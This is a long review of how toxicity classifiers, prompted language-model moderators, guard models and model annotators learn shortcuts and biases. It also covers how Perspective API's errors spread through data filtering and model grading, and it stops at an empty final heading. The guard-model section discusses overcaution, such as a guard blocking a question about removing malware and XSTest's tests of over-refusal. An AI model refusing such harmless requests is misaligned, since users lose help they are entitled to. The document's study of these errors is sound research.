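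Deep feature reweighting (DFR) replaces only the last layer of a trained model. In the bird photographs, waterbirds usually appear against water and landbirds against land. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that an ordinary model's worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7% when they replaced the backgrounds with grey. The model had learned to recognise the birds but gave the background too much weight. DFR therefore fits the new last layer on a small set with equal numbers from each group. Only this set needs group labels.

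DFR cannot recover information that the network has discarded. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) point out in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* that useful features sometimes disappear before the last layer. They report better worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks when they refit the classifier on features from all layers.

All three methods produced similar worst-group accuracy on CivilComments-WILDS with BERT. The first three rows come from Liu and colleagues. The last comes from Kirichenko and colleagues, whose ordinary model scored 55.6% and 92.1%.

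| Method | Group labels used | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | To choose settings | 57.4% | 92.6% |
| JTT | To choose settings | 69.3% | 91.1% |
| Group DRO | On all training comments | 69.9% | 88.9% |
| DFR | On a small balanced set | 70.1% | 87.2% |

Some of these gains may come simply from flagging more comments, which a lower threshold would also do. Liu and colleagues' ordinary model correctly classified 57% of toxic comments that mention Christians, its worst group, and 96% of acceptable ones. Liu and colleagues also report that balancing the toxic and acceptable comments in training was enough to give about the same worst-group accuracy as group DRO.

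JTT seems to have worked in much the same way. Based on the figures Liu and colleagues report, its first model misclassified about 97% of the toxic comments in each identity group and at most about 1% of the acceptable ones. It had apparently learned to call nearly everything acceptable. The second model's training data included each misclassified comment six times, which raised these comments' share of the data from about 11% to 43%. This is close to ordinary label balancing and has little to do with comments on which an identity shortcut fails.

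JTT also depends on when the first model's training stops. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) warns that JTT can fail if that model overfits the training data, because the model then makes few mistakes for JTT to collect.

### The UNMASK comparison

Ravuru and Srivastava also compared several training methods on CivilComments-WILDS, using the patterns that UNMASK had found. For DFR, they used each pattern to sort training comments into four groups (toxic or acceptable, with or without the pattern) and drew equal numbers from each. This means that nobody has to label identities in the training data. The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over three training runs.

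| Method | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 59.0% | 55.7% |
| DFR | 71.8% | 72.1% |
| Retraining the whole model on the same groups | 67.0% | 71.8% |
| Erasing the patterns from the model's representation (LEACE) | 65.4% | 64.6% |
| Product of experts | 66.0% | 64.9% |

They left out JTT because their ordinary BERT model misclassified only about 3% of the training comments, too few for the method to work.

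DFR did best with both models. With BERT, average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%, a smaller drop than the five points in Kirichenko and colleagues' experiment. RoBERTa, which had more pretraining, started lower than BERT but ended at about the same level. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that heavier pretraining may make a model learn demographic shortcuts more deeply. Two models are too few to establish that, but the similar final scores are consistent with the idea that both had learned useful features and weighted them badly.

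DFR is not the best choice for every task. In natural language inference, it lowered BERT's worst-group accuracy from 62.1% to 37.9%. Ravuru and Srivastava think the cues in that task are too spread out across the three labels for a new last layer to correct.

Another test casts doubt on how much of the improvement on toxicity comes from identity patterns. Ravuru and Srivastava also ran DFR on BERT with groups based on the ten words with the highest PMI, all insults. Worst-group accuracy averaged 64.8%, almost six points higher than with ordinary training, though it varied widely between runs. Groups based on insults cannot balance mentions of Muslims or gay people, but they contain equal numbers of toxic and acceptable comments. Part of DFR's gain may therefore come from balancing the labels, and the rest from the identity patterns.

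Using a product of experts to suppress identity cues may make a classifier less accurate on toxic comments. BERT's worst-group accuracy was 66.0% when the biased model used UNMASK's patterns, compared with 69.3% when it used only the ten insults. Relative to the average of three simpler pattern lists, UNMASK's patterns made BERT more accurate on acceptable comments about each of the eight identities, by up to 6.1 points, with the largest gains on comments that mention Black or LGBTQ people. But they made BERT less accurate on toxic comments about each identity, by up to 5.9 points.

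As with masking, a model that ignores the word "Muslim" flags fewer harmless comments about Muslims but also misses some attacks that the word had helped it catch. Average accuracy over the 16 groups was 77.6% with UNMASK's patterns and 77.7% with ordinary training, so the method mainly moved errors from some groups to others. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on whether a website removes flagged comments automatically or has moderators check them first.

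### When the labels are biased

Group DRO, JTT and DFR all treat the training labels as correct. Suppose a dataset contains 100 AAE posts with swear words, of which 20 are toxic. Annotators label those 20 as toxic, but they also label 40 of the harmless posts as toxic. The table compares a classifier that reproduces the annotators' labels with one that makes no mistakes.

| | Copies the labels | Makes no mistakes |
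|---|---|---|
| Posts flagged | 60 | 20 |
| Accuracy according to the labels | 100% | 60% |
| False positive rate according to the labels | 0% | 0% |
| Actual false positive rate | 50% | 0% |

The labels make the worse classifier look better, and its measured false positive rate is zero because the 40 harmless posts are labelled toxic. Group DRO would treat the perfect classifier's 40 supposed misses as poor performance on toxic AAE posts and train it to flag them. JTT would repeat those posts in training if its first model had correctly classified them as harmless. Balancing the dataset for DFR would stop the estimated dialect from predicting the label, but two-thirds of the AAE examples labelled toxic would still be harmless.

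Penalties and biased-model ensembles depend less on the labels, because they can suppress a cue even if annotators consistently misjudged it. But the rest of the model still learns from the same labels, and a test scored against those labels would count some of the model's corrections as mistakes.

Zhou and colleagues tried correcting the labels instead. They gave GPT-3 four examples of AAE sentences rewritten in white-aligned English and asked it to rewrite the AAE tweets. If a classifier classified the rewritten version of a tweet labelled toxic as harmless, they relabelled the original as harmless. This changed the labels of 954 of the 8,260 AAE tweets labelled toxic. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changes and on average agreed with 84% of them.

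A model trained on the corrected labels had a false positive rate of 12.7% on AAE tweets, lower than with any other method. Its F1 fell by less than one point, but Zhou and colleagues warn that F1 is unreliable here because the test labels have the same bias. They also compared how often each model flagged tweets by white and African American users who had stated their race. This test needs no toxicity labels, but it assumes that both groups are equally likely to write toxic tweets.

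| Training | White authors | African American authors | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.2% | 12.6% | 5.4 |
| Biased model using dialect | 7.5% | 12.6% | 5.1 |
| Random third | 8.3% | 13.2% | 5.0 |
| AFLite | 7.3% | 11.6% | 4.3 |
| Hard third | 6.4% | 11.7% | 5.3 |
| Corrected labels | 6.9% | 10.6% | 3.7 |

Training on the hard third looked like the best automatic method for AAE when judged by the labels, but it left the gap between authors almost unchanged. Relabelling reduced the gap by about a third. However, the sample contained only 12,000 tweets. If African American users wrote them in proportion to their numbers in the survey, the fall from 12.6% to 10.6% represents about 20 tweets.

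The relabelling could also only change toxic labels to harmless ones, so it was likely to reduce flags somewhat even if the changes were wrong. GPT-3 changed "Retweet if you fuck with this" to "Retweet if you like this", which preserves the meaning, but other rewrites could remove real abuse along with the dialect. Zhou and colleagues advise against using the method in practice and recommend recruiting annotators who speak AAE or have studied it.

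Correcting only the training labels would not be enough for developers who use the other methods, because they also choose settings by accuracy on labelled validation data. If the validation labels are biased, this will favour the model that best reproduces the bias. Developers who suspect this bias need at least validation and test sets that people familiar with the dialect have relabelled.

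## Shortcuts in language models used as moderators

Instead of training its own toxicity classifier, a website can give a general language model its policy and a post, and ask whether the post breaks the policy. The model is not trained on a labelled collection of posts, where it could learn that football predicts sexism, but it may have picked up similar associations from the enormous amount of other text it was trained on.

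Developers also fine-tune smaller language models on labelled prompts to screen what people type into chatbots, which again exposes the models to artefacts in their training data. Researchers use language models instead of people to label posts, then train a classifier on those labels, so any consistent mistake by the language model ends up in the classifier's training data.

### Models prompted with a policy

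On HateCheck, Hy4 and DeepSeek missed hateful statements about women more often than the same statements about other groups. Wang and Song also counted how often a model's verdict on a hateful sentence changed when only the group was changed. This happened in 10.5% of the templates for Hy4, 6.2% for DeepSeek, 2.2% for GLM and 0.9% for MiniMax.

The older problem of flagging harmless mentions of particular groups seems to have faded, since false alarms differed only slightly between groups when the sentences were otherwise identical.

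The models also had to explain each verdict. When Hy4, DeepSeek or GLM missed hate against women, 56% to 73% of the explanations denied that the sentence targeted a group or treated it as a personal matter. For the same sentences about other groups, at most 7% did so. Hy4 also missed hate against immigrants unusually often, and its output described "Allowing any more immigrants into government will ruin our country" as legitimate political commentary. Wang and Song sorted the explanations by searching for set phrases, and an explanation may not reflect how a model reached its verdict. The pattern still suggests that the models applied a stricter test for hate when the target was women, rather than failing to recognise hostile words.

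Adding HateCheck's definition to the prompt did not close the gap for women, even though the definition includes sex. It also made one model miss more hate against immigrants, whom the definition does not mention. What a policy leaves out can therefore affect a prompted model's decisions, even when the model fails to apply something the policy includes. Anyone who changes the policy should test the model again on each group.

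Reclaimed slurs are harder to test because people disagree about them. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) concludes that automated moderation does not capture communities' differing attitudes towards reclaimed language. If members of a group disagree about a word, no single label is right for all of them, so even a model that understood the context perfectly would make decisions that some of them reject.

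There is less evidence on dialect, which HateCheck does not test. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), an audit of how language models moderate reclaimed slurs, cites Dorn and colleagues (2024), who found a gender-queer dialect bias in language models' detection of harmful speech. For African American English, a useful test would repeat what Sap and colleagues did with older classifiers and compare error rates on posts by authors who had stated their race.

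### Commercial moderation services

Many websites buy moderation as a service. They send text to a company and get back a score, but cannot inspect the model. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) audited five such services: OpenAI's moderation endpoint, Perspective, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, Google's Natural Language API and Amazon Comprehend. They sent more than five million queries based on four datasets.

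The services often relied on identity terms such as "black" to predict hate speech. They wrongly flagged counter-speech, reclaimed slurs and posts about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people. All five also missed implicit hate, especially against LGBTQIA+ people. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the others.

Hartmann and colleagues recommend that companies give customers better guidance on setting thresholds. This would help customers who have chosen a poor threshold, but it cannot fix both missed implicit hate and wrongly flagged posts about minorities. Lowering the threshold catches more implicit hate but also flags more harmless posts, and raising it does the opposite.

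The audit covers older technology. The model dates it lists are from 2023, and Amazon's service used BERT-type models. The audit shows that the faults found in research classifiers had reached commercial products, but it provides little evidence of how a language model released in 2026 would perform.

### Asking ten questions instead of one

*xList-Hate* (Girón, Miralles and colleagues, 2026) tried to prevent shortcuts by asking a language model ten yes-or-no questions about a post instead of asking whether it is hate speech. Each question goes in a separate request so that one answer cannot influence another. The questions include whether the post targets a protected group, uses a slur, dehumanises people, calls for their exclusion or wishes them harm. Another is whether the writer endorses the message or is only quoting it, a distinction that many classifiers miss in counter-speech.

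A decision tree, a short series of if-then rules learned from a labelled dataset, then turns the ten answers into a verdict. The tree receives only the answers, not the words, so it cannot learn that a topic or a name predicts the label. It can still learn how that dataset's annotators defined hate speech, for example whether they required more than an insult.

The checklist does not remove the language model's own errors. A model that treats "women like you" as a remark about one person will probably also answer "no" when asked whether the post targets a protected group. But a moderator can see from the checklist which answer was wrong.

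Girón and colleagues tested eight language models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They trained the decision tree on each of three datasets and tested it on the other two, as well as on HateCheck and a small dataset called ETHOS. For comparison, they fine-tuned each language model on the same data. The table gives the average ROC AUC over the eight models, calculated from the paper's results.

| Training data | Checklist, same dataset | Fine-tuned, same dataset | Checklist, other datasets | Fine-tuned, other datasets |
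|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring Hate Speech | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| HateXplain | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Stormfront | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

The fine-tuned models had a clear lead on the dataset they were trained on, but a much smaller lead or none on other datasets. Part of their advantage evidently came from patterns specific to the training data, which could be shortcuts or the annotators' definition of toxicity. Fine-tuning still had a higher average score than the checklist on other datasets in 16 of the 24 combinations of model and training set.

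Girón and colleagues nevertheless describe the checklist as more robust, mainly because of its relative AUC, which is the score on a new dataset divided by the score on the original one. A classifier that does badly on the original dataset can therefore look robust. With the smallest model and Measuring Hate Speech as the original dataset, the checklist scored 0.64 on the original and 0.68 on the others, or 107% of its original score. The fine-tuned version kept only 95% of its original score, falling from 0.89 to 0.85, but it scored higher than the checklist on all five datasets.

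The tie for HateXplain also depends heavily on one model. Mistral 24B, fine-tuned on HateXplain, scored 0.92 there but only 0.66 on average elsewhere, while the checklist with the same model scored 0.90. Without Mistral 24B, fine-tuning leads by 0.85 to 0.81. This drop could be due to a failed training run, but a held-out test would not reveal such a failure.

The checklist had a clearer advantage over simply asking the model for a verdict. For Mistral 24B, it raised the score from 0.63 to 0.80 on HateXplain and from 0.88 to 0.96 on HateCheck. However, the checklist also had worked examples in its prompts and a tree trained on labelled posts, which the simple question lacked, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from dividing up the question.

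### Guard models and alarming words

A guard model screens a language model's prompts, its replies, or both. Most guard models learn from labelled examples and are prone to a keyword shortcut. If nearly every training prompt containing the word "malware" asks for help writing malware, a guard can do well on a held-out test by flagging the word. It will then block a question about how to remove malware from a laptop.

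*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk, Vidgen and others, 2023) tests for this reaction with 250 safe questions that contain alarming words, 25 for each of ten types. *aiXamine* (2025), a collection of safety tests that includes XSTest, lists types such as words with two meanings, figurative language, requests for definitions and harmless targets, as in killing weeds in a garden. Like HateCheck, XSTest has contrasting examples, which are 200 unsafe questions made by small edits to safe ones. For example, "kill a Python process" (stop a computer program) becomes "kill a person".

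XSTest was designed to find language models that refuse too much, but a guard model's false positive rate on its safe questions measures the same fault. Each type has 25 questions, so one error changes that type's rate by four percentage points.

In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) give examples of harmless prompts that their small guard model wrongly flagged. It flagged "What is your least favorite part about family gatherings?" as hate and a question about whether to charge people for a newsletter as crime. They attribute these errors to words such as "charge", "punish" and "burn". This explanation is plausible for some of the examples, but they based it on reading the prompts and did not test whether replacing the words changed the verdicts. They also did not count how often such errors occurred.

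Some of the apparent errors came from disputable labels in the test data. "I need a hit man. Can you find me one?" was labelled "safe", while a question about how to "wipe out the competition" was labelled "unsafe". "Yes, that is the one" was also labelled "unsafe", probably because annotators had judged it as part of a longer conversation. Zaratiana and colleagues conclude that test scores underestimate their guard. That may be true, but wrong labels can also hide errors when a guard makes the same mistake as the annotators.

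### Guard models on unfamiliar datasets

A guard made by fine-tuning a large language model still depends on its training data. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) compares versions of one guard, built on an 8-billion-parameter model and trained on three collections of prompts. The table gives F1 on unsafe prompts, with results on held-out prompts from the training collection in bold.

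| Trained on | Aegis 2.0 | WildGuardMix | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | **88.0** | 82.9 | 70.4 |
| WildGuardMix | 82.3 | **88.9** | 69.3 |
| ToxicChat | 79.4 | 73.8 | **83.7** |

In every column, the version trained on that column's collection did best, by 6 to 13 points. All versions in a column were tested on the same prompts, so the gap cannot come from differences in the share of unsafe prompts. As with toxicity classifiers, it could come from differences in definition, missing topics or shortcuts.

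Guard datasets also have their own artefacts. Some guards judge replies, and their developers often collect replies from language models that have already learned to refuse harmful requests. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) found that in two such datasets, WildGuardMix and GR-Train, replies to harmful prompts were almost always labelled "unharmful" if they contained refusal phrases. A guard can therefore learn to recognise these phrases instead of judging the content of the reply.

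Some developers train guard models to write out their reasoning before the verdict. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) trained the same small language model with and without this reasoning and found no difference in average F1 (81.4 for both). When Na generated the reasoning again, the majority verdict changed for only about 5% of inputs, which suggests that the verdict was usually fixed before the model wrote its reasoning. The comparison does not show whether reasoning reduces reliance on keywords, because average F1 on ordinary test sets can stay the same while the kinds of error change. XSTest would be a better test of keyword reliance.

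### Pairing harmful prompts with harmless ones

The most direct attempt to remove the keyword shortcut is *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a prompt guard released by Astroware AI in July. Its developers wrote a policy with 2,940 subcategories and used language models to generate training prompts from it. They paired each harmful subcategory with a harmless one that covers the same topic in much the same vocabulary. The arson subcategory, for example, shares "accelerant" and "ignition point" with questions about fire investigation.

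Like the counterfactual pairs described earlier, this method is meant to stop shared words from predicting the label, but it changes the purpose of a request rather than a few of its words. The developers also kept both halves of each pair in the same part of the data. If one half had been in the training set and the other in the test set, the guard could have scored better because it had already seen the topic.

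Of the 1.26 million prompts, 35% are harmful, 48% are harmless but close to a harmful topic, and 17% are ordinary requests. On seven English test sets, the smaller model, with 0.8 billion parameters, had a false positive rate of 4.3% and missed 9.5% of harmful prompts. Its average F1 was 90.9, compared with 87.0 for the best other guard. The larger model, with 4 billion parameters, had a false positive rate of 4.7% and missed 7.7% of harmful prompts according to one table, but 3.5% and 9.6% according to another.

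These results do not show that the pairing works. The developers did not train a version without the pairs, and HaloGuard also differs from other guards in its policy, size, base model and large share of harmless prompts. Replacing the harmless half of each pair with unrelated harmless prompts would test the pairing, similar to Dixon and colleagues' test with random passages.

HaloGuard also has some advantage on the test sets. To make the generated prompts sound natural, the developers modelled them on real ones, including prompts from the training portions of Aegis, Aegis 2.0, WildGuardMix and ToxicChat. Four of the seven test sets come from these collections, and HaloGuard's largest leads were on two of them, ToxicChat and WildGuardMix. In the experiment by Islam and colleagues, training on ToxicChat raised the score on that test by 13 points. Some of the other guards had similar advantages.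 WildGuard, for example, was trained on WildGuardMix.

HaloGuard's developers then reviewed 1,420 of its errors against their own policy. They judged the test label wrong in 77% of the supposed misses, such as a request for a joke about men that was labelled "harmful". Correcting these labels reduced the smaller model's miss rate from 9.5% to 3.1%. The developers reviewed only cases in which the guard and the label disagreed, so they could not find harmful prompts that both had marked safe. Such a review can hardly lower the score, yet they call the corrected figures conservative. The finding on false alarms is more informative. Only 3% were labelling mistakes, so nearly all were real errors even by the developers' own standard.

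Translation introduced a new artefact into the training data of an earlier version of HaloGuard. The developers had translated only the harmful prompts into other languages, so every non-English prompt in the data was harmful. The guard then flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as harmful with near certainty. The developers corrected this by translating harmless prompts as well.

False alarms are still common in some languages. In the developers' multilingual evaluation, the smaller model's false positive rate was 69% for South Asian languages such as Hindi and Tamil, and 63% for Southeast Asian languages. The rate was 22% for English, 23% for languages in Arabic script, and 23% for Chinese, Japanese and Korean combined. Unfamiliar scripts can't fully explain the high rates, because several of the Southeast Asian languages use the Latin alphabet. The developers attribute the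 high rates to the small share of harmful prompts in South and Southeast Asian languages, but that share was even smaller for Chinese, Japanese and Korean.

HaloGuard also cannot replace a toxicity classifier, because it detects requests for harmful help. Its developers deliberately left out insults and hate speech that contain no request, and a crude insult on its own scores near zero.

### Language models as annotators

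Language models can label posts much faster and more cheaply than people can. The main risk is that their mistakes are consistent. A person who labels 1,000 of 25,000 posts can affect only 4% of the data with a personal labelling habit, and other annotators may outvote them. When one language model labels every post, the same systematic error can occur throughout the dataset, and asking the model again will usually produce the same answer.

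*Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) compared labels from GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, with human labels on 7,838 texts written by language models. The labels matched in 86.4% of cases. GPT-5-mini labelled 748 texts hateful that people had labelled non-hateful, and 270 texts non-hateful that people had labelled hateful. The reported precision and recall imply that it marked about 18% of the non-hateful texts as hateful. Some of these disagreements may be human errors, since people's labels contain biases too, but random mistakes on either side would not explain this imbalance.

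Results can be worse in languages with less training text. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026) had 17 models label 5,000 Bangla texts that mentioned any of 21 identities, such as women, Hindus and artists. The models showed widespread bias, often confused the labels and gave different answers after small changes to the instructions. Two teams that worded the instructions differently could therefore produce datasets with different artefacts.

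*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) used TikTok comments about immigration to test whether classifiers inherit such errors. The language models over-flagged comments about border control. These comments made up about 1% of the test set, but four to five times that share of the false positives from classifiers trained on the models' labels. For a classifier trained on human labels, the figure was 2.4 times, so the topic was difficult for that classifier too.

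An inherited bias would produce this result, but the test set contained only about 11 comments on border control, so one or two different verdicts could change the ratio considerably. Leaving out the topic changed macro F1 by at most 0.004, so an inherited bias of this size would barely affect the overall score. The classifiers trained on model labels scored slightly higher overall than the one trained on human labels.

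Larger gaps may have larger effects. If Hy4 labelled a training set and repeated its pattern of errors from HateCheck, a classifier trained on it could learn that hostility towards women is more acceptable. A test set that Hy4 had also labelled would not reveal this.

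## Classifiers that filter training data and grade other models

A toxicity classifier can also pass its errors on to other models. Researchers use scores from classifiers, including Perspective API, to label data for new classifiers, choose training text for language models, and measure how toxic those models' output is.

### How researchers came to depend on Perspective

Jigsaw launched Perspective in 2017 and never charged for it. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) report in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that it handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. They found 241 papers that used or studied it. Researchers used it as a baseline for other classifiers in 83 papers, to evaluate language models in 61, to study online discussions in 50 and to filter training data in 29. The other 18 were critiques.

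Jigsaw publicly defines a toxic comment as a rude or unreasonable comment that is also likely to make people leave a discussion. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the annotators' instructions required only one of these two conditions. An annotator could therefore label affectionate swearing between friends as toxic because it seemed rude, even though it would drive nobody away. Labels like this strengthen the link between rude words and the toxic label.

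Jigsaw published part of the annotation scheme but did not document who the annotators were or how they worked. Outsiders can measure Perspective's errors on identity terms and dialect, but without that information they cannot tell whether the errors come from the annotators, the instructions or the choice of comments.

The scores are also easy to misread. Jigsaw normalised them on data that were half toxic, so a score of 0.7 means, at best, a 70% chance of toxicity in a collection with that balance. If only 1% of otherwise similar texts are toxic, the same score means a chance of about 2%.

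Jigsaw retrained the model from time to time without giving users version numbers and warned that it could not announce every update. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service. It cites lower demand for a standalone tool and offers no direct help with switching to another tool.

### Labelling data

The best-known dataset with Perspective's labels is *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), which contains about 100,000 sentences from web pages. *RealToxicityPrompts* takes 25,000 sentences from each quarter of Perspective's scale and splits each sentence into a prompt and a continuation. Researchers test a language model by giving it the prompts and scoring what it writes next. A prompt counts as toxic if its Perspective score is above 0.5, regardless of how a human reader would judge it.

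Researchers have also used Perspective's scores as training labels. Hartmann and colleagues cite DExperts, a method for steering language models away from toxic text. Its developers then evaluated the method with Perspective.

### Filtering training data

To filter a language model's training data, developers score each document and discard those above a threshold. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) used Perspective to filter C4, a large collection of web pages. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on each version of the dataset and had each model continue every prompt 25 times. The last two columns show how often at least one of a prompt's 25 continuations scored above 0.5.

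| Documents removed | Share of C4 kept | After toxic prompts | After non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 87% | 44% |
| Score above 0.2 | 85% | 63% | 28% |
| Score above 0.1 | 57% | 56% | 20% |
| Score above 0.05 | 22% | 41% | 17% |

Human raters also found the filtered models' output less toxic, so the improvement was not just an artefact of the scoring. But the models became worse at predicting text, especially text about or by minority groups. The original model had a loss of 3.41 on Wikipedia sentences about both male and female actors, but after filtering, the loss was higher for the sentences about women. Among the ethnic groups compared, the loss rose most for text about Hispanic Americans, which the original model had predicted best. It also rose more for tweets in AAE than for white-aligned tweets, although AAE already had the higher loss (5.53 compared with 4.77).

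The strictest filter discarded 78% of the documents, so some of the general damage may come from less varied text. Training on a random 22% of C4 would show how much.

In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) applied four detoxification methods to GPT-2, an already trained language model, instead of filtering its original training data. All four methods are based on the human labels in Civil Comments. One trains the model further on non-toxic comments, two steer its choice of words, and the last generates ten replies and keeps the one that a classifier scores as least toxic.

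Xu and colleagues measured the effect with perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A higher value means that the model predicts the text less well. One of the steering methods, PPLM, multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless white-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. They had used Perspective to remove toxic tweets from the second set, so the damage extended to tweets that Perspective scored as harmless.

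The AAE comparison used tweets paired with white-aligned versions of the same content. Perplexity was about three times as high on the AAE versions before detoxification and almost 400 times as high under the strongest setting of GeDi, the other steering method. That setting is extreme, but the ratio rose steadily as the setting increased. Crowd workers also compared the models' replies to 50 prompts in each dialect. They judged replies under all four detoxification methods less toxic than the original model's, but consistently rated replies to AAE prompts lower in quality.

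Xu and colleagues blame misleading correlations in the toxicity labels. This explanation fits research on classifiers, but the experiment did not include a version trained on corrected labels. The methods were also trained on news-site comments and tested on tweets, and an unfamiliar style could worsen predictions more for a dialect that the model already predicted badly.

### Newer evidence on filters

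A filter's effect depends heavily on its threshold. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) applied several filters to sentences from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and counted how many mentions of named people each one removed.

| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective, score of 0.8 or more | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
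| Small classifier trained on Jigsaw's data | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| List of mostly sexual words | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |

At this threshold, Perspective removed very little and treated the four groups almost equally. Welbl and colleagues used far stricter thresholds. The comparison also covers only people with a Wikidata entry, so it provides little evidence about words such as "gay" or about dialect.

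Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) found in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* that the word list flagged 76.8% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. The classifier trained on Jigsaw's data flagged 20.5% and 23.0% respectively, so it showed no such bias against transgender people. All these percentages are much higher than they would be for ordinary web text, because the comparison included only sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged.

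Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that the filters flagged. The sample deliberately over-represented sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, so this figure does not estimate how often filters are wrong.

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) tested 16 filters for language, toxicity or quality on web pages. Thirteen were more likely to remove text classified as AAE than text classified as white-aligned English. The researchers used only pages that the dialect model had classified with a probability of at least 80%. But when three AAE speakers checked similar pages from C4, they found features of AAE in only 31% of those scored between 80% and 90%, and in 23% of those scored higher. Many of the pages without these features were lists of search terms or musicians' names. Some of the filters may therefore have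 been rejecting junk pages, so the count of 13 is probably weaker evidence about how filters treat AAE than it seems.

Filtering can also make a language model less useful for moderation. For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on different selections of text. Removing documents with high Perspective scores reduced toxic output but made the models worse at answering questions and, after further training, at recognising toxic text.

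In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) added posts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, to a fixed amount of clean training text. The more posts they added, up to 25% of the total, the more toxic the models were before any detoxification. But the posts made toxicity easier to suppress by adjusting a model's internal activations, and models trained on them were less toxic after this treatment for the same loss of general ability. This is evidence against removing all toxic text, at least for small models that developers will detoxify later. It does not show what happens when a filter removes harmless text by mistake, since most of the 4chan posts were probably toxic.

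### Grading with a changing classifier

Perspective's unannounced updates made results from different years hard to compare. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the prompts in *RealToxicityPrompts* in February 2023. The number labelled toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676, which they report as a 49% reduction, though their counts give 46%. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 changed the other way.

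They also rescored the output of 37 language models in HELM, a benchmark that adds new models over time. HELM had scored each model when it was added, so older entries reflected an older version of Perspective. On the benchmark's main toxicity measure, scores changed for 13 models and ranks for 24, though the least toxic models barely moved. One OpenAI model, text-curie-001, rose from 35th to 23rd place because its share of toxic output fell from 10.7% to 9.0%, even though its replies were the same as before.

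The study does not show which version was more accurate. The newer one may have corrected false alarms, missed more abuse, or both. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that researchers publish their models' output with the date of scoring and rescore earlier output before making comparisons. For benchmarks like HELM, they suggest rescoring a fixed set of texts whenever a new model is added. If those scores have changed, the output of every earlier model needs rescoring too.

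### When the grader shares the model's shortcut

Using one fixed version of the grader would make scores comparable, but models could still score higher by copying its errors. Suppose two language models each write 1,000 acceptable replies, and the grader wrongly flags 20% of the replies that mention gay people and 1% of the others.

| | Replies that mention gay people | Replies wrongly flagged | Measured toxicity |
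|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100 | 20 + 9 = 29 | 2.9% |
| Model B | 10 | 2 + 10 = 12 | 1.2% |

Model B appears less than half as toxic only because it avoids the subject. If its developers had filtered the training data with the same classifier that grades the model, they would have removed a fifth of the harmless documents about gay people. This could make the model avoid the subject, which would improve its toxicity score. Similarly, a new toxicity classifier trained on the grader's labels scores best if it repeats the grader's mistakes.

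Welbl and colleagues filtered with Perspective because it most closely matched the automatic test. They also had people rate the output. After strong detoxification, the raters judged most of the continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75 to be non-toxic. This is partly because false alarms make up a larger share of flags as toxic output becomes rarer.

Of the most heavily filtered model's continuations that scored above 0.5 for toxicity, 30.2% contained the word "gay", so rarity does not explain which continuations were flagged. Developers could lower the model's toxicity score further by making it avoid the word, without making its output any less toxic.

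The automatic scores also suggested a dialect gap that the raters did not find. At least one continuation scored as toxic for 22% of AAE prompts and 14% of white-aligned prompts. Human raters gave the continuations average toxicity scores of 0.02 and 0.04, respectively, on a scale from 0 to 1, a difference well within the margin of error for 100 samples per dialect.

Hartmann and colleagues argue that this circularity amplifies errors throughout language model development. Other studies have measured parts of the process, including the errors in Perspective's scores, the damage from strict filtering and the false alarms in grading. Nobody has measured how much the whole loop has changed widely used models, and Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that their claims about the loop rest on qualitative evidence and their literature search. They cite Xu and colleagues as evidence that filtering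 removes minority groups' text from training corpora, but that study tested detoxification of a finished model. Stranisci and Hardmeier's results show that a lenient threshold may remove very little.

A direct test would train two copies of a model, one on text filtered by Perspective and the other on text filtered by a classifier that makes fewer identity-related errors. Perspective and human raters would then grade both models. If Perspective gave the first model better grades and the raters did not, the difference would measure how much sharing Perspective's errors improves a model's grade.

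Hartmann and colleagues point out that Perspective's faults are unusually well documented because Jigsaw published training data, technical papers and its own tests for bias. Researchers had less material to criticise from companies that published less, so Perspective's record does not show that it was worse than its competitors.

### Replacing Perspective

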